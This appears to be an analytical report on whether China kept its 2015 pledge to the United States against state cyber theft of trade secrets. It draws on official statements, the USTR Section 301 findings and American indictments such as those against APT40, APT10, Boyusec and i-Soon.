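Attorney General Loretta Lynch and Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson presented the ministerial dialogue as a "means of ensuring that these commitments are upheld" in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement Attorney General Loretta E. Lynch*. However, its agenda covered only the handling of requests for help. Guo Shengkun, China's minister of public security, co-chaired the first round for China in Washington on 1 December 2015. The department's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015) lists representatives from China's Ministry of State Security and the American intelligence agencies, but no Chinese military body.

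The ministers agreed on guidelines for requests and reviewed cases that the two sides had raised with each other in September. Chen (2015) reported in *Consensus reached on cybercrime*, an article for the state-owned China Daily, that the planned hotline would connect officials up to ministerial level.

One of the cases concerned the theft of personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported after the meeting that an investigation had found the theft to be an ordinary crime, not a state operation. The *Washington Post* reported that China had arrested hackers it held responsible. In October the *Post* had reported that the arrests before Xi's visit followed an American request, and that those hackers had stolen commercial secrets. Neither government named the hackers, so it is unclear whether the two reports concern the same people.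 If the arrests were real, they are the best sign that the new channel worked. But China had investigated itself, and Washington could not question the suspects or confirm that they were the right ones.

At the second round, in Beijing in June 2016, an under secretary stood in for the American cabinet members, according to The Diplomat's *China US Talks on Cybercrime* (2016). The two sides settled the hotline's scope and procedures and planned to test it before September. They also decided to exchange malware samples regularly. They promised to prioritize fighting commercial theft of intellectual property, alongside child pornography, terrorism, email fraud and online firearms sales, according to "The World and Japan" Database's *Joint Summary of Outcomes* (2016).

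According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016), by the third round, on 7 December 2016, the hotline had opened and officials were keeping a joint status report on cybercrime cases. They also proposed to tell each other whether the technical data they shared had been useful. The ministers recommended meeting once a year, half as often as Obama and Xi had promised. They renewed the commitment to refrain from commercial cyber theft but left out the words about knowingly supporting it. The omission was probably loose drafting, since the full sentence returned ten months later.

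Guo said that the dialogue had brought "tangible results", according to CRI English's *China, US urge maintenance of bilateral dialogue mechanism to combat cybercrime* (2016). Outsiders cannot check this claim because none of the official summaries gives the number of requests, the share answered or the outcome of any trade-secret case. The summaries also record no discussion of whether either government had broken the pledge.

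Trump and Xi reorganised the talks in April 2017 at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate. They set up four new dialogues, one of which combined cyber security with law enforcement. In *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue Held* (2017), the trade association USITO called that dialogue a continuation and expansion of the 2015 one. The agenda had expanded when the new dialogue met on 4 October 2017, and covered the deportation of Chinese nationals, the narcotics trade and fugitives as well as hacking.

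The two governments repeated the full pledge at that meeting, confirmed that all documents from the earlier rounds remained valid, and intended to keep using the hotline. They hoped to make enough progress "to make possible another Dialogue in 2018" (U.S. Department of Justice, *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue*, 2017). In *Cybersecurity talks ramp up, show promise*, Zhao (2017) wrote in China Daily that the two governments had reassured each other and wanted to do more together.

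The dialogue on cyber security did not have a second round. In July 2018 James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think-tank, said Chinese officials had told him that the United States was interested in resuming talks, possibly that autumn. The dialogue had therefore lapsed before Washington publicly alleged a violation, so American officials had no regular meeting at which to press the charge.

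The PLA stayed outside the process throughout. The American military wanted to discuss cyber operations with it, but the Chinese side said existing forums were enough. The Council on Foreign Relations' *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations* attributes this reluctance to lingering anger over the indictment of the five PLA officers.

### American assessments before the trade dispute

Four days after Obama and Xi announced the agreement, Senator John McCain asked James Clapper whether he was optimistic that it would end Chinese cyberattacks, and Clapper answered "No". In his written threat assessment of February 2016, Clapper promised to monitor compliance. He wrote that private experts had seen limited continuing activity from China but had not verified state sponsorship or the use of stolen data for commercial gain.

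In April 2016, Admiral Michael Rogers, then director of the NSA, told senators that Chinese hackers were still entering American companies' networks, and that the question was whether they passed what they took to Chinese industry. He did not claim in public to know the answer. President Obama went somewhat further in late 2016, judging that Chinese commercial spying had decreased but not ended.

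Clapper's successor, Dan Coats, reported in May 2017 that Chinese activity continued at significantly lower volumes than before September 2015. He attributed this finding to private security experts, so it added little independent support to the company counts. He repeated the finding in February 2018, this time also citing the intelligence agencies. He added that most detected operations against American private industry focused on defence contractors with security clearances and on information technology and communications firms.

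Those targets do not show whether China complied, because any of them might interest a military or intelligence service. Coats neither said that China was keeping the pledge nor accused it of a breach.

### The Section 301 findings

The accusation came five weeks later from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade agreements and recommends tariffs. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows USTR to act against unreasonable or discriminatory foreign practices that burden American commerce. In March 2018, USTR published a 215-page report on Chinese technology practices. In a passage quoted by Asia Times, it wrote that the Chinese government had "conducted and supported cyber intrusions into US commercial networks" for more than a decade.

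Hacking was one of USTR's four findings. The others concerned pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology, restrictions on their licensing terms, and state-directed purchases of American firms. The *Section 301 Investigation Fact Sheet* puts the damage from China's practices at $50 billion a year, averaged over three years. Peter Navarro, the White House trade adviser, told reporters that this figure excluded losses from cyber theft, which he put in the hundreds of billions. The estimate behind the tariffs therefore did not depend on the hacking finding.

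The most revealing material on hacking came from American intelligence. According to the March report, Chinese state-owned companies could formally ask China's intelligence services for information on competitors, give feedback on what they received and exchange information through a classified communications system. As an example, the report said that the oil company CNOOC had requested intelligence on American oil and gas firms and on shale-gas technology. The navigation case lacked this kind of evidence. But USTR did not publish the underlying intelligence, so readers cannot check its description.

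Much of the remaining evidence was already public, including the indictment of the PLA officers, security companies' reports and press accounts. These sources overlap, and when USTR cites a security company's finding, its endorsement is not independent evidence.

The evidence was also old. Mitchell (2018) reported in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*, for the newsletter Inside Cybersecurity, that the only specific example from after 2015 was a 2017 indictment over hacking by people at a Chinese technology company. Christopher Painter, the State Department's former top cyber official, told Mitchell that the report did not clearly show a violation. Painter wanted to know whether the administration could show that the state had acted, not just people "associated" with it.

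The age of the evidence was less of a problem for USTR's purpose, because a theft in 2012 could still help show a practice that burdened American commerce. But a 2012 theft could not breach a promise made in 2015, so the CNOOC example does not show whether China kept its pledge. It does show that a system for commercial tasking had existed, which makes it more plausible that some of that system survived.

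USTR was also defending a policy. It had carried out the investigation and recommended the response, and a finding that China was reforming would have weakened the argument for tariffs. This is a reason to seek confirmation from officials who had no tariffs to justify. USTR had less motive to exaggerate hacking in particular, because its other three findings could have supported tariffs without the one on hacking.

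The State Department did not provide that confirmation. In July 2018 it told Mitchell that the United States was "closely monitoring China's adherence" and declined to comment on USTR's specific allegations. Washington also had not publicly taken the steps that Painter listed for responding to a breach, which included formally notifying China of a violation and imposing sanctions. Lewis said most people thought the deal was holding. An unnamed industry source described a working consensus that observable theft had "decreased but not gone away", and Obama had said something similar in 2016.

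### The accusations of November 2018

The US government's position hardened within three weeks in autumn 2018. On 1 November Attorney General Jeff Sessions recalled China's 2015 commitment and said it obviously had not been kept. He was announcing charges over secrets taken from the memory-chip maker Micron. That case centred on employees who changed jobs, so it was poor evidence about a pledge on hacking.

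Rob Joyce spoke a week later, on 8 November, at a conference in San Francisco. He was the NSA's senior adviser for cyber security and had been the White House's cyber coordinator until that spring. When asked whether China was violating the agreement, he said, "We think they are." He also said that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since the two governments made it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?* He said compliance was "not black and white", but that China was "well beyond the bounds today of the agreement".

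In another report of the same event, Bloomberg (2018) wrote that Joyce had seen China's behaviour "erode in the last year" and described a resurgence of hacking and attempted theft. He said he did not know "that a switch was flipped", according to MeriTalk's *Joyce*. The Hill's *NSA official* quotes him telling the audience that accepting an agreement in 2015 instead of imposing sanctions had not been a bad idea, because it had "a marked effect on how the Chinese were behaving".

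His two statements cover different periods. "Dramatically" describes the change in attacks between the period before the agreement and 2018, while "erode" describes the change over the previous twelve months. If Chinese hackers had made 100 attacks a month before the summit, ten a month in 2017 and 30 a month in late 2018, attacks would have fallen by 70% since the agreement but tripled in a year.

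The pledge also does not allow a set number of thefts, so even a large reduction does not amount to compliance. A reduction does bear on whether the agreement was worth making, and Joyce clearly thought it was. Whether China kept its promise depends on the purpose of the thefts that continued.

Joyce offered only his word on that point. As reported, he gave no figures and described no specific theft of business secrets. Bloomberg's paraphrase attributes the new attempts to people based in China, and only "sometimes" to the government itself. He also mentioned probing of the American power grid, which may be alarming but is not theft of trade secrets. Still, his accusation deserves more weight than the other American ones. The NSA is better placed than a trade office to intercept an order, and Joyce credited the agreement with a success, which an official building a case for punishment would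 have had reason to omit.

In an update on 20 November, USTR accused China of a continuing state-backed campaign of cyberattacks that was growing in intensity and sophistication. It concluded that China had "fundamentally" not changed its practices on technology and intellectual property. IndustryWeek's *US Accuses China of Continuing IP Theft* interprets the timing as a move by the administration's hawks, ten days before Trump and Xi were to meet at the G20 summit in Buenos Aires. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin was pressing for a return to negotiations.

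The timing is a reason to be suspicious of the update's emphasis, but Joyce had independently described the same deterioration. His account is also more informative than USTR's because it includes the earlier improvement. USTR's claim of more than a decade of intrusions does not reflect the large drop that the director of national intelligence had reported.

### Beijing's account

The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying rejected Joyce's accusation, saying that the American claims "lack factual basis". Beijing had also denied commercial hacking before the 2015 agreement, so its denials cannot show whether anything changed.

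China set out a longer defence in a white paper on 24 September 2018, the day a new round of American tariffs took effect. It attributed its technological progress to its own research and lawfully acquired technology, rejected the charge of theft, and accused Washington of bullying its trading partners. Like the Section 301 report, the white paper defended one side's tariffs, so it deserves the same caution.

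Chinese officials also insist that China is a victim of hacking. Xi said so in Seattle before the summit, and he had evidence from the Snowden documents, which showed that the NSA had broken into Huawei. That operation came before the pledge and appears to have served intelligence purposes, so it does not show that the United States violated it.

Later Chinese accusations cover years after the 2015 agreement. In March 2020 the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 attributed to the CIA an eleven-year hacking campaign that lasted until 2019. The targets included aviation, oil and internet companies, research institutes and government bodies. The company based its attribution largely on similarities to CIA hacking tools that WikiLeaks had published. Like the American company reports on China, its report links tools and victims to an agency but does not show that any rival firm benefited.

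China's national computer emergency response centre came closer to alleging a breach in December 2024, when it accused an American intelligence agency of stealing trade secrets from an institute that designs advanced materials and from a large company in energy and digital technology. It later said that the intruders had worked during business hours on the American east coast and stopped on major American holidays. If the attribution is right, this was cyber-enabled theft of confidential business information by a government, which fits most of the pledge's wording. Intent is again missing, since the centre named no American company that received the files.

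CrowdStrike's report on seven companies in 2015 had the same gap. The Chinese centre also belongs to the state that made the complaint. Attackers can also imitate someone else's working hours.

### Who checked the United States?

Nobody appears to have published an assessment of American compliance comparable even to FireEye's graph, such as a count of American intrusions into Chinese companies before and after September 2015. The dialogue could have helped, since its summaries refer to malicious activity from either country, but they record no Chinese complaint about American hacking. If Guo raised one, neither side disclosed the answer.

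US congressional committees and agency inspectors general can examine secret operations, and they may know whether the NSA or the CIA has ever passed a Chinese company's secrets to an American competitor. But they answer to American institutions and usually report in secret, so Beijing has no reason to accept their silence as proof that this has never happened.

Some indirect evidence is in Washington's favour. Cohen, the former CIA deputy director, argued in 2026 for ending the ban on helping American companies, which he would hardly have needed to do if the agency had been ignoring it. The United States also has few state-owned companies, and an agency that secretly favoured one private firm would invite lawsuits and complaints from the others. This makes routine violations less likely but does not rule out individual ones.

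### Whether the pledge still stands

Neither government appears to have formally renounced the pledge, which they last jointly affirmed in October 2017. American officials continued to cite it as a standard that China had failed to meet, as Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein did in December 2018 when he announced charges against two Chinese hackers.

The rule had spread beyond the two countries. The G20 adopted similar language in November 2015, and China made a parallel commitment to Australia in April 2017. Painter argued in 2018 that these promises gave Beijing a reason to hold back even if relations with Washington collapsed. But the promises kept the ambiguity of the original agreement. CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) describes a grey zone that leaves room for disputes over non-compliance.

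By 2026 both governments were discussing hacking in terms other than those of the 2015 agreement. After the Beijing summit in May, Trump said that the United States does what China does, without distinguishing commercial theft from other spying. The two presidents agreed on an AI incident channel at their September summit, but neither summit appears to have restored the cyber dialogue or produced a new statement of the pledge. China's commerce ministry appealed to Washington's own rules when it objected to the CIA deputy director's remarks in September.

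## What criminal cases and leaked files show

American prosecutors have given the public many examples, while the officials who accused China in November 2018 gave almost none. An indictment is a formal accusation that a grand jury approves after hearing only the prosecution's side. It proves nothing by itself, but prosecutors have to set out in it who did what and when. Investigators can obtain emails, payroll details and text messages that a security company would never see, so prosecutors can allege who gave the orders, what the hackers took and who was meant to benefit.

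If the allegations are true, hackers working for the MSS in Hainan very probably broke the pledge in 2017. The other cases are weaker evidence of a breach. One of them, which observers cited in 2018 as a sign of continuing theft, covers only events up to May 2015, before the pledge was made.

### The jet engine case

The 2018 case concerned an airliner engine that a French manufacturer was developing with an American partner while a Chinese state-owned company worked on a comparable one, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Zhang Zhang-Gui* (2018). Prosecutors did not name the engine, but Free Malaysia Today's *US charges Chinese intelligence officers for jet engine data hack* (2018) pointed to the LEAP, which powers Airbus and Boeing jets and, in another version, China's new C919. A grand jury in San Diego charged ten people, including two officers of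 the MSS bureau in Jiangsu province and two Chinese employees of the French company.

Prosecutors had text messages that showed the chain of command. In November 2013 a Jiangsu intelligence officer offered to bring one of the employees "the horse", meaning a Trojan horse, or malware disguised as a harmless program. On 25 January 2014 the employee infected a company laptop from a USB drive and texted the officer that he had planted the horse that morning. The officer told his section chief and said he had briefed the division director. A month later, after American investigators had warned France about a suspicious web address, the officer asked the section chief whether the address belonged to his team, and within hours one of the hackers had deleted the address.

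The messages link named officials to a specific break-in, and the state-owned company's competing project suggests a commercial purpose. An airliner engine also has a less obvious military use than missile guidance software. China's foreign ministry called the charges groundless.

But the case cannot show a breach of the pledge, because all of the alleged conduct predates the pledge. The main conspiracy ran from January 2010 to 7 May 2015, ending more than four months before Obama and Xi announced it. The two other hacking counts end in early 2014. *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired*, the U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the case, gives the same dates for the main conspiracy.

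The date of the charge made the spying look more recent than it was. Prosecutors filed the indictment on 25 October 2018 and announced it five days later, just over a week before Rob Joyce accused China of violating the agreement. Free Malaysia Today described it as the third major corporate espionage case involving Chinese intelligence officers since the previous month, but that was a count of new charges, not new spying. The case number begins with 13, which indicates that prosecutors opened the case in 2013 and were adding to it in 2018.

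The end date also does not show that the Jiangsu bureau stopped hacking in May 2015. Prosecutors charge what they can document, and they may have been unable to track the hackers after that.

| Case | Alleged conduct | Charge filed | Alleged conduct after the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyusec | 2011 to May 2017 | September 2017 | Theft from one company, December 2015 to March 2016 |
| Jet engine (Zhang) | January 2010 to May 2015 | October 2018 | None |
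| APT10 | 2006 to 2018 | December 2018 | Hacking continued, but no theft has its own date |
| Li and Dong | More than ten years, up to 2020 | July 2020 | Hacking continued, including for COVID-19 research |
| APT40 | July 2009 to September 2018 | May 2021 | Several dated thefts in 2016 and 2017 |
| i-Soon | 2016 to 2023 | 2024 | All of it, but mostly against governments, media and critics of Beijing |

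### Boyusec, a theft without a sponsor

The first of these cases became public on 27 November 2017. It was also the first American indictment of Chinese hackers since the one against PLA officers in 2014, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Alleged Chinese Intelligence Officers Indicted by DoJ*. The three defendants worked for Boyusec, a company in Guangzhou that presented itself as a provider of security services. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Wu Yingzhuo* (2017) describes three victims:

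- At Moody's Analytics, an American economic research firm, the hackers secretly forwarded a prominent economist's incoming email to accounts they controlled. They set this up in August 2011, and one of the defendants read the messages in 2013 and 2014.
- At Siemens, the German engineering group, they stole passwords in June 2014 and about 407 gigabytes of data between June and August 2015.
- At Trimble, an American maker of satellite positioning equipment, they took at least 275 megabytes in January 2016.

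Only the theft from Trimble came after the pledge. The hackers took less than a thousandth as much data from Trimble as from Siemens, but the files they chose were valuable. Trimble had spent about three years and millions of dollars developing a product that would let builders, surveyors and farmers use phones and tablets to find their position to within a few centimetres. The stolen files included a design for the receiver, test data, production costs, market research and the timetable for the product's release.

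The theft resembles one of the navigation cases in FireEye's report. FireEye did not name the victim, so they may be separate incidents.

The pledge's second test, theft of business secrets, is easy to apply here because prosecutors identified four trade secrets and the days the hackers took them. If the charges are accurate, hackers completed a theft within four months of the summit, which none of FireEye's published examples showed.

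The evidence of commercial intent is also strong. Prosecutors said that the project had no military applications, and a product's release date would have little military value. They also said that the files would have helped a competitor develop and market a similar product without the research costs, but they did not identify the competitor.

The case fails only the test of state conduct or knowing support. Viswanatha's *U.S. Indicts Three Chinese For Alleged Cyberattacks on Moody's, Siemens* (2017) noted that the indictment did not specify whether the defendants had any connection to the Chinese government. Other sources linked them to a government, but not consistently. CCDCOE's *Wu Yingzhuo, Dong Hao and Xia Lei indictment (2017)*, an entry in a cyber law reference work, records a belief that Boyusec was the threat group APT3 and a contractor for the MSS. SiliconANGLE's *Three Chinese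 nationals indicted over alleged state-sponsored hacking* (2017) cites Reuters for an affiliation with Unit 61398 of the PLA. In CyberScoop's *DOJ reveals indictment against Chinese cyberspies that stole U.S. business secrets*, security researchers said the group belonged to an operation connected to a foreign intelligence agency.

The disagreement weakens both attributions. Boyusec might have worked for either or both, but it also advertised its services to Chinese companies. One of those companies could have bought Trimble's files without any official knowing. Prosecutors may have had evidence of a government role and kept it secret, but the public case does not establish whether the state was involved in the theft.

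The only specific example of hacking after 2015 in USTR's March 2018 report seems to come from this case. Christopher Painter's objection that the report did not show state action was therefore fair. The case is consistent with a breach of the agreement but does not prove one.

### APT10's many victims

In December 2018 prosecutors in New York charged two members of APT10, a hacking group in the northern city of Tianjin. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Zhu Hua* (2018) covers hacking from 2006 to 2018. Prosecutors said the defendants worked for a local technology company and "acted in association with" the MSS's Tianjin bureau, but they named no MSS officer and described no order. In the jet engine case, prosecutors made the stronger claim that hackers worked at an MSS bureau's direction.

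The group's first campaign reached more than 45 organisations in at least 12 American states, including seven aviation, space or satellite companies and two NASA centres. In the second campaign, from about 2014, the group broke into managed service providers, which run other companies' computer systems remotely. A provider holds the administrative passwords of many clients, so the hackers could move from its network into its clients' networks. Prosecutors listed clients in banking, mining, biotechnology, health care and car parts, in at least 12 countries. The group also took personal details of more than 100,000 US Navy personnel.

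The second campaign also affects how to interpret the intrusion counts, because a break-in at one service provider may expose dozens of companies but can appear in a security firm's records as a single compromise. If Chinese groups had moved from attacking companies one by one to attacking their suppliers, the count of compromises would have fallen more than the number of companies at risk.

The case has two gaps as evidence of a breach. First, prosecutors alleged that the group aimed to steal intellectual property and confidential business information, but they gave no separate date for any theft from a company. The campaign against service providers began before the pledge and was still running in April 2017, so at least some intrusions came afterwards. Second, prosecutors identified no company that was meant to benefit. Targeting a car-parts supplier or a mining company makes a commercial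 motive plausible, but the same group also went after Navy records and NASA centres, which are ordinary espionage targets.

The charges reflect the second gap. Prosecutors did not charge the two men with stealing trade secrets or allege, as they had in the Boyusec and jet engine cases, that the hackers acted for "commercial advantage and private financial gain". One reason may be that APT10 usually deleted the copied files from the compromised computers, which made it hard to establish what it had stolen.

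### APT40 and the Malaysian railway

The strongest case concerns the threat group APT40. It became public on 16 July 2021, seven weeks after a grand jury approved it, according to Marañon (2021) in *Justice Department Charges Four Chinese Nationals Working for Global Intrusion Campaign*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Ding Xiaoyang* (2021) names three officers of the MSS's Hainan bureau and one hacker. It also cites Xi's 2015 commitment and describes hacking before and after he made it.

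Prosecutors alleged that the Hainan bureau ran the hacking through a front company, Hainan Xiandun, whose registered address was a university library. A computer science professor helped with the payroll. The bureau's officers arranged paid holidays, hacking training and MSS performance awards, and secretly sponsored student hacking competitions to find recruits. The bureau hired linguists to translate what the hackers stole. If this is accurate, the state employed the hackers rather than just supporting them.

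The operation seems to have continued through the months when FireEye's graph shows very few active compromises. On 23 October 2015, four weeks after the summit, the group planted malware at a New Jersey company that services aircraft. In November one of the MSS officers was overseeing recruitment of more hackers. From December to January the group read internal email at a Pennsylvania university and sent infected messages to defence contractors and maritime research companies in four countries. More than 60 of the acts prosecutors listed came after the pledge, so they cannot all be left over from old operations.

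The most important thefts after the pledge differ in what they suggest about purpose:

- **A Swiss chemicals company.** Between August and November 2016 the hackers took about 900 files of specialty formulas. The company's products include paints for ships, which both navies and commercial shipyards use.
- **A California university.** In June 2017 they took research on sound under water, which is useful for detecting submarines.
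- **The New Jersey aircraft company.** In September 2017 they took proprietary data on fire-suppression systems, along with contact details for people connected to the authorities at two American ports.
- **A Virginia defence contractor.** In November 2017 they took data on US Navy submarine systems and missiles launched from submarines. This is plainly military espionage.
- **A Malaysian railway company.** In December 2017 they took data while China Railway Engineering Group was seeking a contract from it, worth billions of dollars, to build a high-speed line. A week later they stole data from a Malaysian political party that would have had a say in a Chinese state company's railway bid.

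The railway theft comes closest to meeting all three of the pledge's tests. The evidence of state conduct is about as direct as an indictment can provide. Prosecutors named the MSS officers who ran the hackers' company and described how they managed it, but did not publish a specific order to hack the railway company.

It is slightly less certain that the hackers took business secrets, because prosecutors wrote only that they stole "data" from the company. Internal data from a customer that is choosing a contractor would normally be confidential business information, but it is unclear whether the files concerned the tender or something else. The Swiss formulas are better evidence that business secrets were stolen.

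To show intent, prosecutors named the Chinese company that stood to gain and the contract it wanted. They also alleged that the hackers stole some foreign data to help state-owned enterprises win contracts. Knowing what a customer will pay or what rivals have offered is valuable to a bidder but of little use to an army. Beijing could reply that building a railway abroad is part of its foreign policy and that all governments spy on negotiations that matter to them. But the pledge makes no exception for strategically important contracts, and a theft with both commercial and strategic motives would still be partly intended to give a company a competitive advantage.

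Prosecutors did not allege that China Railway received the files. Delivery is not required for a breach of the agreement, but proof of it would have made the hackers' purpose much harder to dispute. In some other parts of the indictment, prosecutors only inferred the purpose. For example, they wrote that the work of a research centre studying Ebola would have interested Chinese drug companies.

The group also had a clear military customer. From 2012 to 2017, one of the officers kept in contact with submarine-design institutes of a state-owned shipbuilder. Much of the maritime hacking probably served these institutes. APT40's record therefore suggests that the agency stole commercial information along with other kinds, rather than working mainly for business, and that this theft continued after September 2015.

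Even a conviction would not settle whether China broke the pledge, because a breach requires both state involvement and a commercial purpose, and neither of the American offences charged requires both. Economic espionage, one of the two charges against APT40, requires a benefit to a foreign government or a body it controls, but the benefit need not be commercial. No government has to be involved in the trade-secret offence charged in the Boyusec case, which requires only an economic benefit to somebody other than the owner.

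### i-Soon and the meaning of "knowingly support"

In February 2024 an unidentified person posted a large set of internal files from the Chinese hacking contractor i-Soon on the code-sharing site GitHub, including staff chats, contracts and sales material. The files were important because they came from inside a contractor, whereas the public had previously learned about the trade mostly from victims and foreign investigators. Later that year, prosecutors in New York charged eight people from the company and two police officers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Wu Haibo* (2024) describes the business in detail.

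i-Soon had more than 100 employees at times and earned tens of millions of dollars in 2021. Its main customers were bureaus of the MSS and of the Ministry of Public Security, the national police. It dealt with at least 43 of them, and they sometimes operated independently of one another. It charged roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, with an extra fee for analysing the contents. It also sold hacking software and trained police officers to hack for themselves.

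Sometimes a bureau gave i-Soon a particular target, as when police officers asked for the accounts of a Chinese dissident in the United States. At other times i-Soon broke in on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer. In 2022, for example, its staff stole email from the New York State Assembly and offered it to several MSS offices. To attract interest, they pointed to a message from members of a religious group banned in China.

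An offer to sell stolen access could also lead an agency to issue instructions. i-Soon's hackers got into about 200 email accounts at an American religious organisation and tried to sell access to them. At least one agency expressed further interest and sent instructions. The 200 inboxes would have brought in between $2 million and $15 million if i-Soon had sold each one separately at its usual prices. A buyer would probably have wanted only a few, but the potential revenue shows why a contractor might hack a target before anyone had agreed to pay.

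Most of the named victims were governments, news organisations, religious groups and critics of the Communist Party. The pledge does not cover political spying on them. The closest to a commercial target was a state research university, where i-Soon took data from several systems in early 2020 and compromised a web server for a health sciences centre. Prosecutors did not describe that data as a trade secret. They charged i-Soon with hacking for commercial advantage and private financial gain, but the gain was the contractor's own fee, so the charge does not show that the hacking sought the kind of competitive advantage the pledge covers.

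Contractors could easily sell business secrets in the same market, which would make the words "knowingly support" difficult to apply. Suppose a contractor steals the design of a medical scanner without being asked. It offers the files to an MSS bureau, which declines, and then sells them to a Chinese manufacturer. The bureau may not have known about the theft beforehand, but its payments for other stolen data kept the hackers employed, and its officers knew how the contractor obtained what it sold.

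The pledge's text leaves unclear whether a government breaks it only by knowingly supporting a particular theft, or also by paying a firm it knows to be hacking for profit. On the narrower reading, the bureau is innocent. Even if it had bought the scanner design after the theft, a breach would be hard to show on that reading, because a purchase can't easily support a theft that has already happened. A second such purchase would be harder to excuse, because by then the contractor would have reason to expect a buyer and the bureau would know it.

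Intent also becomes unclear, because the contractor wants a fee, the bureau may want intelligence, and the manufacturer wants a product. The pledge appears to refer to the government's intent, so a government could finance large-scale commercial theft and still truthfully say that it never meant to help a company.

A case from July 2020 suggests that protection is a third form of support. Prosecutors accused two hackers, Li and Dong, of working for themselves and for the MSS for more than ten years. Courthouse News reported that John Demers, then head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, said the state let such criminals profit from their own hacking because they were on call to do its work. He said the goal was to obtain foreign companies' intellectual property, including COVID-19 research. But Alabama Public Radio (2020) reported that Li and Dong also allegedly stole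 information for the MSS on military satellites, microwave systems and laser systems.

If Demers was right, officials knew about the private thefts and chose not to act. Obama had accepted that Xi could not answer for every private hacker, but that concession hardly covers people the MSS itself employs part-time. Giving them immunity from arrest in return for their work would count as knowing support on any reasonable reading. Such support is difficult to prove, because an accuser has to show that officials deliberately left the hackers alone.

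A government with 43 local buyers may also not know what it is supporting. A bureau in one province can buy stolen files without telling Beijing or a bureau in another province. Leaders could therefore sincerely make a promise that their own agencies break. This does not excuse the leaders, since the pledge binds the whole government, including the buyers.

### What the courts have tested

Most of the defendants in these hacking cases are in China, which does not hand over its own intelligence officers, so American courts have not tested the main allegations. The Justice Department says in its announcements, such as *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged*, that defendants are presumed innocent. No defence lawyer has questioned the attribution of APT40 or asked what was in the railway company's files.

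A related case did go to trial. Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, an MSS officer, and extradited him to the United States in 2018 on charges of trying to steal GE Aviation's designs for a jet engine part. According to SOFREP's *Two more Chinese spies charged with attempting to steal US aviation secrets*, he was expected to be the first spy with formal ties to the Chinese government to stand trial in America. A jury in Cincinnati convicted him in November 2021, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Xu worked for the Jiangsu bureau involved in the jet engine case, and he was still pursuing GE's technology after the pledge.

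The verdict makes the wider allegations more credible because it shows, on evidence the defence could challenge, that an MSS bureau sought commercial aviation secrets after September 2015. But Xu mainly worked by cultivating an engineer and inviting him to China, not by breaking into a network, so his case falls largely outside a pledge about cyber-enabled theft.

Before the main cases, Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman, pleaded guilty in March 2016 to conspiring with hackers in China to steal data on American military aircraft, partly to sell it. His plea confirmed that the same hacking operation could serve both the military and private profit. His crimes ended in 2014, before the agreement, so they do not show whether China complied with it.

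Prosecutors also choose which cases to bring. They need evidence they can reveal without exposing an intelligence source, a victim willing to cooperate, and approval from superiors who may have diplomatic reasons to speed up or delay an announcement. No one can therefore estimate from the indictments how often China broke the pledge. They can show that breaches probably happened, but the number of indictments in a year may not reflect the number of thefts.

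The selection of cases is also one-sided. Prosecutors in all of them used the American law against computer hacking, which exempts lawfully authorised work by US intelligence agencies. An American officer who hacked a Chinese manufacturer under proper authority would not face charges under that law, whatever the purpose, so the cases do not show whether the United States complied with the agreement.

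Because cases take time to become public, the record of any recent period is incomplete. APT40 broke into the New Jersey aircraft company in October 2015, and the public learned of it in July 2021. When American officials debated in 2018 whether China was keeping its word, prosecutors had the best evidence that it was not, but they would not release it for another three years. With the same delay, a theft from October 2024 would become public in July 2030.

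## Why restraint gave way

No single cause explains both the fall in observed Chinese hacking and its later return. American criminal charges and tighter control inside China probably started the fall, and the 2015 threat of sanctions probably deepened it. The return is harder to explain, but by late 2017 Beijing had little reason to fear a penalty specifically for hacking and could expect trade penalties whether it hacked or not.

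Analysts have offered five main explanations. Each implies something different about when hacking should have changed, whom the hackers should have targeted and which agencies should have been involved.

| Explanation | Timing | Targets | Agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi reorganised the army and fought corruption | Hacking falls with the reforms and returns when other agencies take over | Military targets replace companies everywhere | PLA down, MSS up |
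| The sanctions threat deterred Beijing | Hacking falls in summer 2015 and returns as the threat fades | Hackers spare American companies more than others | All hold back |
| The wording left a loophole | Targets change after September 2015, volume changes little | Defence and dual-use technology, but not bids or price lists | No change |
| China became more selective and hid better | Detections fall, but valuable thefts continue | Fewer and richer targets | The most skilled units |
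| American measures removed the reason to comply | Hacking returns after those measures | American companies above all | Any, including the PLA |

### What the two dates rule out

The number of active compromises FireEye observed began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the summit. Four later events therefore cannot have started the decline: the pledge, Obama's sanctions order of April 2015, the leaks about sanctions that summer and the new military force that Xi created on the last day of the year. Any of them could still have prolonged the decline or made it steeper.

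The remaining possible causes are Mandiant's report of February 2013, Xi's anti-corruption campaign, the internet security group he set up and headed from February 2014, and the indictment of five PLA officers in May 2014. The indictment is closest in time to the drop in FireEye's count of active compromises. The Mandiant report is a weaker explanation by itself, because the count was still above 70 fourteen months later. But the count lags behind changes in the rate of new break-ins, so that rate may have started to fall before the indictment.

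The date of the return is less certain. Rob Joyce of the NSA said in November 2018 that China's behaviour had eroded over the past year, which points to late 2017. At the end of 2018, Segal and Laskai wrote in *A New Old Threat* that CrowdStrike, FireEye, PwC and Symantec had reported new Chinese attacks on American companies in the previous year. CrowdStrike ranked China as the most prolific state hacker for the first half of 2018.

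Chinese hacking was already increasing when the first American tariffs took effect on 6 July 2018, so the tariffs did not start the increase. The expectation of tariffs could have, because the US Trade Representative had opened its Section 301 investigation in August 2017. The tariffs may also have encouraged further hacking.

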